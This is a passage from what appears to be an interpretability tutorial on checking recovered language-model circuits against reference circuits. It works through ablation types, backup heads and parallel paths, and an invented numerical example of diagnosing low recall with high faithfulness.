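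Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence, which changed how the S-Inhibition Heads worked. In a prompt with "gave a bone to", Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from "bone" with information from "snack". Substitutions like this restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. These heads, which the published circuit leaves out, look like ordinary influences on the intact model rather than backups that take over when another head fails. Zhang and colleagues call error agreement necessary but not sufficient, since a circuit could reproduce the errors by a different mechanism.

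### A diagnostic order

When a circuit has low overlap with its reference but high faithfulness, five checks can narrow down the reason:

1. **Score the reference.** Run it alone with the same prompts and the same ablation as the recovered circuit.
2. **Vary the ablation.** Test both circuits under mean, resample and zero ablation.
3. **Ablate the recovered circuit and search again.** If the behaviour disappears, restore the early parts and remove only those that write the answer, because a spare route may depend on the same early steps.
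4. **Freeze suspected backups.** Measure their contributions in the intact run, hold them at those values, and ablate the main parts again.
5. **Compare with random circuits of equal size.** Choose random parts from similar layers, and use complete paths if the circuit consists of edges.

In an invented example, a model has a logit difference of 4.0, which falls to 0 when all its attention heads are ablated. The MLPs stay active throughout. The reference circuit has 12 heads, and a discovery method returns eight, six of which are in the reference, so recall is 0.5 and precision is 0.75. With all other heads mean-ablated, the eight give a logit difference of 3.88, so faithfulness is 0.97. Three of the eight write the answer, and the other five influence those three.

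The results below would point to four different explanations. "Missed heads" are the six in the reference that the method did not find:

| Measurement | Backups | Parallel paths | Poor reference | Ablation artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: faithfulness, mean ablation | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Recovered circuit: faithfulness, resample ablation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Recovered circuit: faithfulness, zero ablation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
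| Logit difference without the three writers | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Missed heads' direct contribution in the intact run | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit difference without the writers, missed heads frozen | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Ablating all eight recovered heads would lower the logit difference to about 0.1 in every column, because any spare route also depends on the five steering heads. That test alone would show no redundancy. Ablating only the three writers reveals redundancy in the first two columns, and a new search with the writers ablated would then find the missed heads.

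In the backup column, the missed heads contribute 0.1 in the intact model and 3.1 after the writers are removed. Freezing them at 0.1 prevents this increase, and the logit difference falls from 3.2 to 0.2. The method found every main head, so its recall is 1.0 against a reference without backups. Its recall of 0.5 against the reference with backups is a fault only if the circuit also has to predict what the model does when damaged.

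With parallel paths, the missed heads already contribute 3.1 in the intact run, and a later MLP layer reduces the combined total to 4.0. Freezing the missed heads changes nothing. The low recall is a real fault here because the method missed heads that the intact model uses, even though the circuit works without them.

In the poor-reference column, the reference circuit has low faithfulness when run alone. If adding the two heads that only the method found raises its faithfulness to 0.97, those two belong in it. The researcher should then ablate the six missed heads in several combinations with the others. If the six never matter, the corrected reference consists of the eight recovered heads, and the method's recall is 1.0.

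For the ablation artefact, suppose the missed heads mark where the names are. An average over prompts from the same template preserves this information. A value from a different template points the writers to the wrong word, and zero ablation deletes the information. The reference includes the missed heads, so it should stay above 0.9 under all three ablations. The structural score was right in this case, and the eight heads suffice only under mean ablation.

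Real results will often fall between the columns. If freezing the missed heads lowered the logit difference from 3.2 to 1.7, about half of what they supply after the ablation would be a response to the ablation, and they would supply the rest without it. A small drop may not be specific to the missed heads, so the researcher should also freeze random heads. When Gong and colleagues did this after removing the Name Movers, freezing eight random heads lowered the logit difference by 0.27 on average, with a spread of 0.37. The average was about half the drop from freezing the published backups.

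The comparison with random circuits checks whether the faithfulness test was hard enough. If eight random heads score about 0.05, the recovered circuit's 0.97 is evidence that the choice of heads matters. If they score 0.9, the MLPs or the replacement values may be enough to produce the answer with almost any set of heads. The researcher would then need harder prompts or a stricter ablation before using faithfulness to judge either circuit.
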